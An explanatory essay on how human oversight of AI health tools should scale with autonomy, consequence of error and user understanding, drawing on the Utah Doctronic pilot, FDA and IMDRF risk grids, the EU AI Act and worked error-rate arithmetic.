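# How much human oversight and user understanding AI health tools need

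## What autonomy, consequence and user understanding mean in health AI

AI systems in health care inform or recommend decisions about patients, and in a few places carry them out. Some estimate a patient's risk of a disease or look for signs of it on a scan, some talk directly to the public, and a few complete tasks that used to need a clinician. People disagree about how much human supervision these tools need and how well their users must be able to judge them. Three tools illustrate this disagreement.

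Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through a chatbot called Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). A patient proves who they are, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in health. The program then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it cannot renew controlled substances.

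*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospital software that reads a head CT scan, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of an acute haemorrhage, a fresh bleed inside the skull. A radiologist or an emergency doctor looks at the estimate and the scan, and decides what to do.

A mental health chatbot's output is conversation, and someone in distress may use it alone at night. No clinician sees a reply before the user does, and the user may be in no state to weigh it. Mental health apps already reach young people through official channels. Utah, for example, has an agreement with ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

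### Three things that can vary separately

Autonomy is how far a system's output takes effect without a person approving that case. The CT score has little autonomy, because nothing happens to the patient until a doctor acts. The mental health chatbot has a great deal, even though it only talks, because each reply affects the user as soon as they read it and no one approves it first.

The renewal chatbot shows that autonomy can change while consequence and user understanding stay the same. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Nonalgorithmic instead counts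 the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would make the trial period much longer. Under the draft agreement, patients 250 and 251 may request the same drug from the same program and know equally little about whether it judged their case well, but only patient 250's renewal is reviewed by a physician before it goes to the pharmacy.

Consequence of failure is how severe, fast and reversible the harm is if someone relies on a wrong output. Doctronic's list of 192 medicines includes vitamin E and apixaban, a blood thinner for people with clots or an irregular heartbeat. Renewing vitamin E needlessly usually wastes a little money, but renewing apixaban for someone who has started to bleed can be fatal, as can wrongly refusing it to someone who needs it to prevent a stroke. An output is safety-critical if it can lead to death or serious injury when it is wrong and someone acts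 on it. The same chatbot, at the same stage of review and with the same patient, produces both safety-critical outputs and outputs that could do little harm.

User understanding is the user's ability to tell when an output is wrong or outside the system's competence. Suppose the CT program mistakenly reports a low probability of bleeding. An experienced radiologist can see the bleed on the scan, but a junior emergency doctor may miss it. Both received the same number and were free to ignore it, and a missed bleed is equally dangerous in either case. Knowing how the model works is a different kind of understanding, since an engineer who trained it may not know how to read a head scan. User understanding may also vary within one person, who could well accept advice at three in the morning that they would recognise as bad in the afternoon.

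### Three forms of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor a system and intervene when it creates a risk. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm rarer or milder. The overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. If the overseer lacks either, the organisation has someone to blame but little protection against harm.

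Oversight takes three forms, and each stops different things. Policy writers often use the names "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command". Justin Chen's *Beyond "Human in the Loop"* takes these names from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. The plainer names below match them closely, though not perfectly.

**Case-by-case review** means that a qualified person approves or rejects each output before it takes effect. It is the only form of oversight that puts a person between every wrong output and the patient. How well it works depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and stops. Review can also add errors through false overrides, in which the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Chen warns that a clinician who is overloaded or too deferential will end up rubber-stamping outputs. Psychologists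 call this deference automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Even an ideal reviewer who sees one patient at a time can miss a fault that only shows up across many patients, such as a score that is slightly too low for one group.

**Supervisory monitoring** means that a person watches a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) describes prototypes that control sedation or blood pressure during surgery while an anaesthetist watches and can take over at any point. This suits harm that builds up visibly, such as a gradual fall in blood pressure, because the anaesthetist can see it and change the dose. It does little against harm that is done as soon as the output takes effect. Attention also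 fades when a person has nothing to do but watch. A supervisor responsible for thousands of night-time conversations could read only the few flagged by an alarm, and would miss problems that didn't trigger it.

**System-level oversight** covers checks on the system as a whole, such as audits of samples, error thresholds and the power to suspend it. Doctronic's monthly sample is an audit, and Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. In a second Utah pilot, by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce also requires a physician agreement rate above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. These checks can find faults that no single case reveals and allow a bad system to be withdrawn for everyone at once, but they come too late for a patient whose prescription has already been wrongly renewed.

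Samples also miss rare errors. Suppose 10 of a month's 1,000 renewals are wrong. A 5% sample will miss all 10 about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample will miss all 10 about 35% of the time. The auditor must also recognise any wrong renewals that the sample includes.

Real arrangements don't always fit neatly into these categories. For Doctronic's next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal, as in case-by-case review, but they do so afterwards, when the patient may already have the pills. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight differently. Their "real-time" layer includes both prior review and live monitoring, while separate "systemic" and "compliance" layers cover redesigning the system and enforcing the rules. Chen's "human in command" also includes the decision whether to use a system at all, which comes before there is any output to audit.

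All of these depend on escalation, which means handing a case from the system to a qualified person or an emergency service. Doctronic's program is supposed to escalate when it meets conflicting information, a complex case or a newer prescription at a different dose. Legion's is supposed to escalate at signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. The system can start an escalation only for dangers it can detect. A *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic found no evidence in the public materials that Doctronic's program can see a patient's laboratory results or physician notes, and a program can't escalate a case because of a blood test it never receives. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician, but this depends on their noticing a problem, and therefore on user understanding.

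### Explainability and understanding

Explainability is the degree to which a system's output comes with reasons or evidence that its user can follow and check. It is a property of the system, whereas understanding is a property of the user, but designers can judge explainability only with a particular user in mind. Gaube and colleagues make the same distinction, placing explainability among the technical factors that support oversight and the overseer's knowledge and skill among the human factors.

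Whether a tool explains its output is separate from whether the user can judge that output. If the CT program gave only a number, with no highlighted region, a good radiologist would still catch a wrong one by looking at the scan. If it highlighted the tissue behind its score, a patient would be no better able to tell whether that tissue was blood. A mental health chatbot can give reasons for its advice at whatever length the user wants, but a developer cannot ensure that the user can tell a sound reason from a merely plausible one by adding more text.

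The distinction between explanation and understanding matters for policy because explanations are easier to require. A regulator can inspect a product to confirm that it explains its outputs, but finding out whether users notice wrong outputs takes an experiment in which some users are given wrong outputs.

### Earlier scales and what they left out

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production worked for decades on how people interact with automated machines before medical AI raised similar problems. Their levels of automation grade a machine by how much it does itself and what remains for the person. The familiar scale for cars runs from a driver with no assistance to a vehicle with no driving controls. Such scales measure only autonomy. Festor and colleagues point out that failing to mow a lawn and failing to keep a car in its lane have very different consequences, whatever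 the level of autonomy.

*Software as a Medical Device* (2014), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, sorts medical software by risk. Its categories were a common vocabulary and were not binding. They depend on the severity of the patient's situation and the significance of the software's information. Significance is highest when the software treats or diagnoses, lower when it "drives" care by guiding the next test or treatment, and lowest when it only informs care. Software that treats or diagnoses a patient in a critical situation falls in Category IV, the category with the highest impact. Each step down in severity (from critical to serious to non-serious) or in significance lowers the category by one, to a minimum of Category I. Software that only informs care in a critical situation is therefore in Category II.

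In the forum's examples, software with the same function can differ in consequence. Software that predicts a risk score falls in Category I for migraine in healthy people, Category II for stroke or heart disease, and Category III for colorectal cancer in a high-risk population.

This grid only partly accounts for autonomy. Category III includes both an app that detects from sound that a sleeper has stopped breathing and plays a tone to rouse them, and a program that helps specialists plan radiation treatment. The app acts without anyone's approval, while the planning program supports trained staff. The "treat or diagnose" group likewise includes both software that delivers therapy through a connected device and software that gives a doctor a diagnosis.

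The regulators listed "ability of the user to detect an erroneous output information" and transparency to the user among the factors that affect patient safety, but left both out of the two axes. The definitions still take some account of user understanding. They describe critical conditions as sometimes too urgent for the user to reflect on the output, and slower ones as leaving the user able to detect a mistake. A note adds that software for lay users without specialist support in a serious situation should count as software for a critical one. This rule is sensible but has awkward results. The forum placed a calculator that helps diabetic patients work out an insulin dose in Category II, which fits the note only if a professional supports the patient. Without one, the same calculator would move to Category III. IMDRF (2025) later built on this work with a fuller way of describing a device's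 features and linking them to particular risks.

In 2020 a group at Harvard Medical School brought graded autonomy into medicine with *Defining autonomy in medical AI*. The paper argued that a tool's intended autonomy is critical to assessing its risk, but that nobody had defined the range of autonomy with much nuance. Its proposed levels depend on who monitors and responds to medical events, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and how narrow a setting the tool is for. None of these criteria measures how bad an error would be or whether the user could recognise one. Other researchers drew up their own scales, including David Lyell, whose three levels for AI medical devices appear in Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed*.

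Festor and colleagues applied the idea to a program that sets drug doses. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1 clinicians can see the AI's recommendation, at level 2 the AI changes the dose while doctors continually check it, and at level 3 the AI works alone but can alert a human when it is very uncertain. Level 4 has no human backup, and they doubt it is desirable in health care. Responsibility passes from the human to the AI between levels 2 and 3. On this scale, the renewal chatbot reaches roughly level 3 for both vitamin E and apixaban once prior review ends.

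### The argument and its two rivals

These scales treated autonomy, consequence and user understanding separately, but the central argument is that risk depends on all three together. Risk is highest when a system acts alone, its users cannot judge its output, and a wrong output can seriously harm someone. Developers, hospitals and regulators should therefore base the level of human involvement, explanation and monitoring on all three.

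One view is that a clinician should decide every consequential case, however well the system performs. The opposing view is that regulators should let a system with a proven record act alone within set limits, because the burden of having a human check each case may outweigh the benefit.

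## The view that oversight should rise with autonomy, consequence and lack of user understanding

A health AI system injures a patient when it produces a wrong output, nobody stops it, and the action that follows causes harm. The system's autonomy and the user's understanding both affect whether anyone stops the wrong output, and the consequence of failure is the harm that follows if nobody does. The case for considering all three together is that the risk to the patient depends on how they combine.

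### The premises

The first premise is that autonomy removes the reviewer. If a physician must approve every prescription renewal, a patient gets the wrong medicine only when the program makes a mistake and the physician misses it. Without the physician's review, the program's mistake is enough to give the patient the wrong medicine. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, relates this to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which considers both the probability and the severity of harm. Lenz writes that as a system moves towards full autonomy, oversight decreases and wrong outputs become more likely to cause harm. This premise doesn't imply that a more autonomous system produces more wrong outputs.

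The second premise is that users who can't judge an output no longer act as a check on it. Someone who has injected insulin for ten years will probably question advice to triple the dose, but someone who started last week may follow it. US law already takes some account of this. One test for exempting decision-support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices is whether a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Software can pass this test even if a busy professional might not notice a bad recommendation.

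Users can also check a tool's decision only if they see it in time. If an insulin pump changes its own dose, an experienced patient has little more chance of stopping a mistake than a new patient, at least until symptoms begin. Full autonomy can therefore bypass the user as well as the reviewer. User understanding matters most when a tool gives advice and leaves the action to the user.

The third premise is that severe consequences make each uncaught error more harmful. Consequence needs its own rating because a tool can contribute to serious harm without taking any action itself. For this reason, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* rated effect on clinical decisions separately from autonomy in its 2026 classification of add-on skills for AI agents. Its scale runs from "none" through "informs" and "influences" to "drives". The scale measures how strongly an output shapes a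 decision but not how much harm that decision could cause, so a skill that drives the choice of a vitamin dose could get the same rating as one that drives the choice of a chemotherapy dose.

These premises support a conclusion about risk, but a recommendation about oversight needs a fourth premise, that adding a reviewer, an explanation or a monitor would prevent enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. A reviewer who has ten seconds per case, or who sees only the incomplete record that caused the program's error, may prevent very little harm even where the risk is greatest. Much of the disagreement with the two rival views is about this fourth premise.

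### Adding the factors or multiplying them

The IMDRF's 2014 framework mentioned user understanding but did not make it one of its two axes. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* scores autonomy, consequence and user understanding. It is a protocol for governing AI in immersive psychotherapy, where a patient may, for example, confront a feared situation in virtual reality.

The protocol scores each tool from 0 to 3 on seven factors. Clinical risk runs from wellness education (0) to uses involving suicidality or renewed exposure to trauma (3). Autonomy runs from decision support (0) to a system that selects and advances the exposure by itself (3). A third factor is the gap between the skills staff have and the skills they need. This is close to user understanding but doesn't cover whether patients can recognise a mistake. The other four are data sensitivity, number of users, phase of deployment and resources.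 A total of 14 or more puts a tool in the tier that needs the most governance, 8 to 13 in the middle tier, and 7 or less in the lowest.

Adding the points can rank a clinically more dangerous tool below a safer one. A tool that advances exposure by itself for patients at risk of suicide, run by staff with major skill gaps, gets 9 points for those three factors. If it is a small pilot at one site, with minimal data and a dedicated team, its total is 10, which is in the middle tier. A wellness education tool that only supports decisions and has fully trained staff gets 0 for the same three factors. But if it records biometric data and video, has 500 users, is on commercial release and has tight resources, its total is 11. Some of this is reasonable, since the score covers privacy and workload as well as injury.

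The three-factor argument implies that the factors should be multiplied, because an uncaught mistake matters little if it can't do serious harm, and severity matters less if someone catches nearly every mistake. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, is closer to this approach. It assigns a base risk according to autonomy, then applies multipliers for the context. The evidence it requires depends on the agent's role, autonomy, reversibility, transparency and potential consequences for patients or the trial.

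Reversibility is a useful addition because it lets later checks fix mistakes. The day after an error, an auditor can still correct a wrongly scheduled appointment but not a wrong injection. Transparency is only a weak substitute for user understanding.

### The FDA's grid

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices built with AI that generates text or other content. The paper is a request for comments, not draft guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA left open whether its current legal powers would cover the ideas in it.

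The proposed grid has two axes. One is the activity that the software performs, and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both. The activity axis has four steps, which the law firm Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists with some of the FDA's examples:

1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
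2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action under the supervision of a health professional.
4. Fully autonomous action.

"Action" includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a medicine or starting a set of clinical orders. Doctronic's renewal program would move from the third step to the fourth when physicians stop approving each renewal in advance.

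The FDA's examples show why it uses two axes. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Clot-dissolving drugs can cause a fatal brain bleed, while unnecessary antibiotics rarely do comparable harm. A tool that only gives information can also rank high on consequence. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, highlights three of the FDA paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on consequence, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, or a patient how to adjust their long-acting insulin, ranks high.

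The line between the first two steps is hard to draw, and the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or more personal, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This seems right, because a message that tells a patient their symptoms match a heart attack and that treatment works best within the hour effectively tells them to seek treatment immediately. Conversations make the problem harder, because a chatbot can start with general facts and gradually move towards telling the user what to do. The FDA is therefore considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations instead of single replies.

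The activity axis differs slightly from autonomy, because its first two steps differ in how strongly the output pushes the user, not in whether anyone approves it first. A mental health chatbot has a great deal of autonomy but would fall on one of those two lower steps because it only provides information. A regulator who looked only at the activity axis could underestimate how much oversight such a tool needs.

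### Where user understanding fits

The FDA partly corrects for this by considering who the user is. Functions for patients may carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong output, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports. The FDA raises a similar question about generalists using tools in a specialist's field, according to Arnold & Porter.

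The FDA also singles out laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing, where users often can't verify the basis for an output. Even a cardiologist can't tell that a potassium level is wrong by looking at the number, although a second sample or clinical findings that don't fit might reveal the mistake. Crowell notes that the agency is considering placing such functions higher on the consequence axis, even though they don't direct anyone's actions. Innolitics describes the same treatment for patient-facing functions.

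Moving a tool up the consequence axis because its users can't check it ranks the tool roughly correctly but misstates why it is risky. The wrong potassium level is just as dangerous whether or not the cardiologist can detect it, but it gets through more often if the cardiologist can't. The IMDRF did something similar when it treated lay users in a serious situation as if the situation were critical, and any scheme with only two axes has to put user understanding on one of them. However, the score then no longer shows what to fix. A developer can stop the tool from handling certain drugs or conditions if the danger comes from severity, or add a qualified reviewer or a second measurement if it comes from users who can't recognise mistakes.

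The grid's practical effects are also unclear. The FDA suggests that the evidence it requires could increase with risk, including under a proposed evaluation modelled on how clinicians qualify. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't set a level of scrutiny for each part of the grid. The FDA's paper also doesn't connect the grid to the existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Two companies could therefore agree on a tool's place in the grid but disagree about what evidence the FDA would require for it.

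### The Chamber of Commerce's refinements

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In one of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supported the two axes but wanted several changes.

The Chamber asked for objective criteria for placing a device on each axis, with worked examples from different fields of medicine. It argued that without them, manufacturers could describe similar devices differently and reviewers would have no common standard. It agreed that a disclaimer doesn't make an instruction less directive, but pointed out that companies also need to know what makes an output directive. This is probably its strongest point, since the FDA's continuum gives developers little help in deciding where a particular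 reply falls.

The Chamber also warned against sharp boundaries, where a small difference in how someone describes a device leads to a large difference in regulation. Companies might then design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. The two requests conflict, because clear criteria tend to create boundaries. A graded score could reduce that conflict but lead to more argument over each point.

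The Chamber wanted the FDA to count the harm from escalating too often as well as too rarely. A tool that fails to send a patient to hospital can delay urgent treatment, while one that sends too many people causes unnecessary care and anxiety. The FDA had raised the same concern, and Hall Render adds that too many false alarms can make users trust the tool less over time. A developer therefore can't make a tool safe simply by having it refer everyone to a doctor.

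The Chamber's most contentious request was that the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier because patients use it. It contrasted a tool that gathers information for a later clinic visit with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The contrast is fair, because the later visit gives a clinician a chance to catch any mistake. Patients can also catch some mistakes better than their doctors. A patient knows that they stopped taking a tablet last month, even if their record still lists it. The user's ability to recognise a particular kind of mistake matters more than whether they are a patient, which is only a rough guide to that ability.

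The Chamber would deal with this by having the consequence axis reflect the whole path from output to clinical action, including any human reviewer and their qualifications. This would count the reviewer twice, since the activity axis already separates supervised from autonomous action. It would also let a company lower a tool's consequence rating by naming a reviewer before anyone had measured how many mistakes that reviewer catches.

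The Chamber wanted the grid to guide risk management and evidence without becoming a new legal classification. The FDA hasn't proposed using it as one, but Covington's question about the device classes shows why companies would like the agency to say whether it will.

### Single rankings and changing risk

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies of agents, which are systems that work through a task in several steps, often using outside tools or databases. It uses a single ranking instead of a grid, sorting health agents into four risk tiers, R0 to R3, by how severe the potential harm is and how directly the agent could cause it. Severity corresponds to the FDA's consequence axis, and directness roughly to its activity axis.

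A single tier is easier for a hospital to write into a policy, but it doesn't show why a tool was placed there. An agent that acts alone with moderate consequences could end up in the same tier as an adviser on life-threatening conditions. The agent may need someone to watch it, while the adviser already has a clinician between its output and the patient, so what matters is whether that clinician notices its mistakes. Severity and directness also don't account for the user's ability to recognise an error. Elsewhere in the survey, Xu and colleagues call for stricter safeguards when an agent stops assisting clinicians and starts delivering therapy directly. That shift changes two factors at once, because it removes the clinician's check and the remaining user may be a vulnerable patient.

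Other schemes link tiers to particular forms of oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend direct human involvement in decisions for medium- and high-risk systems, and supervisory monitoring for low-risk ones. In intensive care, *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* bases its tiers on clinical consequence and requires oversight to rise in proportion. Its top tier includes autonomous treatment recommendations, drug dosing, ventilator settings and end-of-life decisions. The framework considers these uses inappropriate for routine care and would confine them to governed research or controlled pilots.

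A tool's risk can also change from one patient to the next. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* gives the example of scheduling a follow-up appointment, which is usually low-risk but becomes riskier if the patient's blood pressure has recently been low or a blood test suggests that their kidneys are failing. The proposed assistant would adjust its oversight to the patient's condition, any missing information and the consequence of a wrong recommendation. This is more precise than giving the whole tool one rating but, like Doctronic's escalation, it works only if the program receives the relevant test results.

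### The arithmetic

A simple formula makes the argument easier to test:

serious harms = cases × error rate × share of errors uncaught × chance that an uncaught error does serious harm

Autonomy and user understanding affect the third term, and consequence affects the fourth. The three-factor argument doesn't include the second term, the error rate. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

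Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong, and each uncaught error has a 10% chance of doing serious harm. With no check, 20 people suffer serious harm. If users catch 30% of the errors, 140 get through and 14 people suffer serious harm. If a reviewer catches 70% instead, 60 get through and the number falls to 6.

| Arrangement for 10,000 cases | Wrong outputs from the system | Errors that reach patients | Serious harms |
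|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% error rate, no check | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| 2% error rate, user catches 30% | 200 | 140 | 14 |
| 2% error rate, reviewer catches 70% | 200 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.2% error rate, no check | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 2% error rate, reviewer catches 70% but wrongly overrides 1.4% of correct outputs | 200 | about 197 | about 20 |

The first three rows support the argument, and changing one number in them shows how the factors interact. The reviewer prevents 14 serious harms when an uncaught error has a 10% chance of causing one. If that chance is 0.1%, the same amount of review prevents 0.14, or about one per 70,000 cases. That difference is the argument for reviewing blood thinners more closely than vitamins.

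A reviewer also prevents more harm when users understand less and catch fewer errors themselves, as the argument predicts. If users catch 30% of errors and the reviewer catches 70% of the rest, the reviewer cuts serious harms from 14 to 4.2. That prevents 9.8 harms, compared with 14 when users catch none. This assumes that the reviewer is equally good at catching the errors that users miss. If users notice only glaring mistakes that the reviewer would have caught anyway, their help adds nothing and 6 serious harms still occur.

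The fourth term is an average over very different mistakes. Suppose a triage tool makes 200 errors, wrongly telling 20 patients to stay at home and wrongly sending 180 to hospital. If the chance of serious harm is 10% for the first group and 0.1% for the second, we would expect about 2.2 serious harms, about 2 of them in the first group. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors could still miss most of the dangerous ones.

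### Two limits

The fourth row of the table shows the first problem for the argument. A system with a 0.2% error rate and no reviewer causes 2 serious harms, a third as many as the reviewed system with a 2% error rate. Judged by the three factors alone, the unreviewed system would rank as more dangerous, because it has more autonomy with the same users and consequences. The factors concern what happens after an error, and a large enough difference in error rates can outweigh them. In this example, an unreviewed system does less harm than the reviewed one whenever its error rate is below 0.6%.

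This also makes real-world comparisons easy to misread. If regulators allow only very accurate systems to act alone, the autonomous systems in use may have better safety records than the supervised ones. That wouldn't show that removing human review made them safer. A fair test would run the same system on similar patients with and without review.

The second limit comes from false overrides, in which the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. The reviewer in the example sees 9,800 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones. Wrongly overriding 1.4% of the correct outputs would add about 137 errors, almost cancelling the 140 that the reviewer caught. The break-even rate for false overrides is the catch rate multiplied by the number of wrong outputs, divided by the number of correct ones. Here that is 0.7 × 200 ÷ 9,800, or about 1.43%.

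The break-even rate falls as the system improves. With a 0.2% error rate there are only 20 errors to find, and a reviewer who catches 14 of them breaks even by spoiling about 0.14% of the correct outputs. If the same reviewer spoiled 1.4%, which is roughly the break-even rate for the weaker system, serious harms would rise from 2 to almost 15.

These figures assume that a false override does as much harm as a mistake by the system, but it often does less. A physician who wrongly withholds a renewal may phone the patient and correct the error within a day. If false overrides do a tenth as much harm, the reviewer in the original example could wrongly override about 14% of correct outputs before cancelling out the benefit of review. But for a drug that a patient can't safely miss, a day's delay may do more harm than the original error would have.

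### What has to stay equal

The argument holds only if the systems make similar kinds of errors at similar rates on similar patients, and if reviewers prevent more harm than they cause by wrongly overriding the system. If either condition fails, the system with less oversight may be safer.

Review must also prevent more harm than its delays cause. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can hinder quick decisions in medical emergencies. In the example above, the reviewer prevents 14 serious harms, but waiting for approval would cause as many if it seriously harmed one in every 700 patients whose output was correct. Harm at that rate may be unlikely for a repeat prescription, but it is a real possibility in stroke care, where the three factors most strongly favour review.

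Adding one check must not weaken another. Patients who know that a doctor has approved a message may stop looking for mistakes in it, and a doctor may look less carefully if a second person will check the case later. The two checks together then catch fewer errors than you would expect from how many each catches alone.

Finally, the number of people who get care must stay about the same. The formula includes only harm from wrong outputs, so it leaves out harm to patients who never receive an output because there aren't enough reviewers. If requiring review halved the number of patients a service could see, it would also roughly halve the harm in the formula, even if the other patients fared badly without care.

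## The view that a clinician should decide every consequential case

If clinician review did more harm through delays and false overrides than it prevented, someone who set oversight by the three factors would have to drop it. Someone who believes a clinician should decide every consequential case would probably keep it, because they think a clinician gives the patient things that an error rate doesn't measure.

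### Who holds the view

Few organisations state the view that strictly. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should support human intelligence, not replace it. Ortho Spine News' *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI* reports that the AMA recommends physicians stay at the forefront of decisions about adopting AI and take an active part in reviewing and validating its outputs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* reports that the AMA also urged a US Senate committee to prioritise physician oversight. Neither position clearly requires a physician to approve each output before it takes effect, since a physician who audits a monthly sample also reviews outputs. The AMA's statement on how the FDA should oversee generative AI calls for "risk-based oversight", which fits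 the three-factor argument at least as well as it fits the view that a clinician should decide every consequential case.

Italian law comes closer to the strict view. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, explain that Italy's Law No. 132/2025 treats AI in health care as auxiliary and affirms that humans are responsible for clinical decisions. They take a similar position on high-stakes psychiatric decisions, such as whether to discharge a patient or treat someone against their will. For low-risk administrative tools, they accept verification and periodic audits. Utah's medical board has objected to the Doctronic pilot, and some US states have passed laws restricting AI therapy.

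This view needs a way to separate consequential cases from the rest. If consequential cases were those with safety-critical outputs, a physician would have to decide every apixaban renewal but not every vitamin E renewal. A clinician would still have to decide the consequential cases even if the tool had an excellent safety record or the user was knowledgeable.

### What a clinician adds

A clinician can learn things about a patient that are not in the data. Psychiatrists rely heavily on what patients tell them, how they behave and how their story changes over time. Suppose a model rates someone's suicide risk as low, but the patient says they have started hearing voices ordering them to hurt themselves. A psychiatrist can act on what the patient says. Madeira and colleagues call it "machine-credentialed disbelief" when a service trusts the score over the patient.

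This is a better argument for having a clinician talk to the patient than for having one sign a form. A physician who approves a prescription renewal using only the patient's questionnaire and a photo of the label has no more information than the program had.

Clinicians can also notice when a patient is unlike the people the developer tested the system on. Madeira and colleagues want psychiatrists to check this before relying on an output, and to override the system when its output doesn't fit the patient. But clinicians can only make this check if the developer tells them who was in the test data. A doctor can see that a patient is on dialysis, for example, but won't otherwise know that the test data included almost no dialysis patients.

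A third argument is that patients can hold a clinician to account. They can ask for an explanation, complain to a licensing board or sue, whereas a program has no licence that a board could revoke. However, patients can also sue the company that made the program or the hospital that used it, so this argument doesn't by itself show that a clinician must make the decision.

The last argument is that a clinician owes the patient a duty of care that software can't. Madeira and colleagues warn that chatbots can seem empathic "without clinical responsibility or capacity for care". The argument is strongest when a decision could take away someone's freedom. Madeira and colleagues acknowledge that AI models may predict suicide better than unaided clinicians in some settings, but a false alarm can get a patient detained. A tool that predicts slightly better but leads to more unnecessary coercion could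 be worse than a less accurate tool that clinicians use more cautiously.

Someone facing detention plausibly has a claim to a decision by a person who has listened to them, even if a program would be right slightly more often. The argument is weaker for renewing a blood thinner prescription, because most patients probably care mainly about avoiding a stroke or a bleed. If a program prevented more of both than physicians did, a physician's duty to the patient might be a reason to let it decide.

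### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include most AI medical devices, because an independent body must assess them before sale. Some simple devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the category.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rules on human oversight. Providers, usually the developers, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

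- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The last requirement can be hard to meet in medicine. If a system controls a patient's blood pressure during surgery, a safe stop can't simply mean cutting off the drug.

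Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve each output of a medical device. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which is closer to the three-factor argument. The article requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For some medical devices, supervisory monitoring with a working override could be enough.

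The duty to guard against automation bias is also weaker than it sounds. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises where people use the system. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Many hospitals may struggle to do this, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready for the Act's obligations, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*.

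Laux and Ruschemeier add that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that automation bias caused a particular decision. A doctor who agrees with a CT program that has missed a bleed may have deferred to the program, or may have studied the scan carefully and made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and users accountable.

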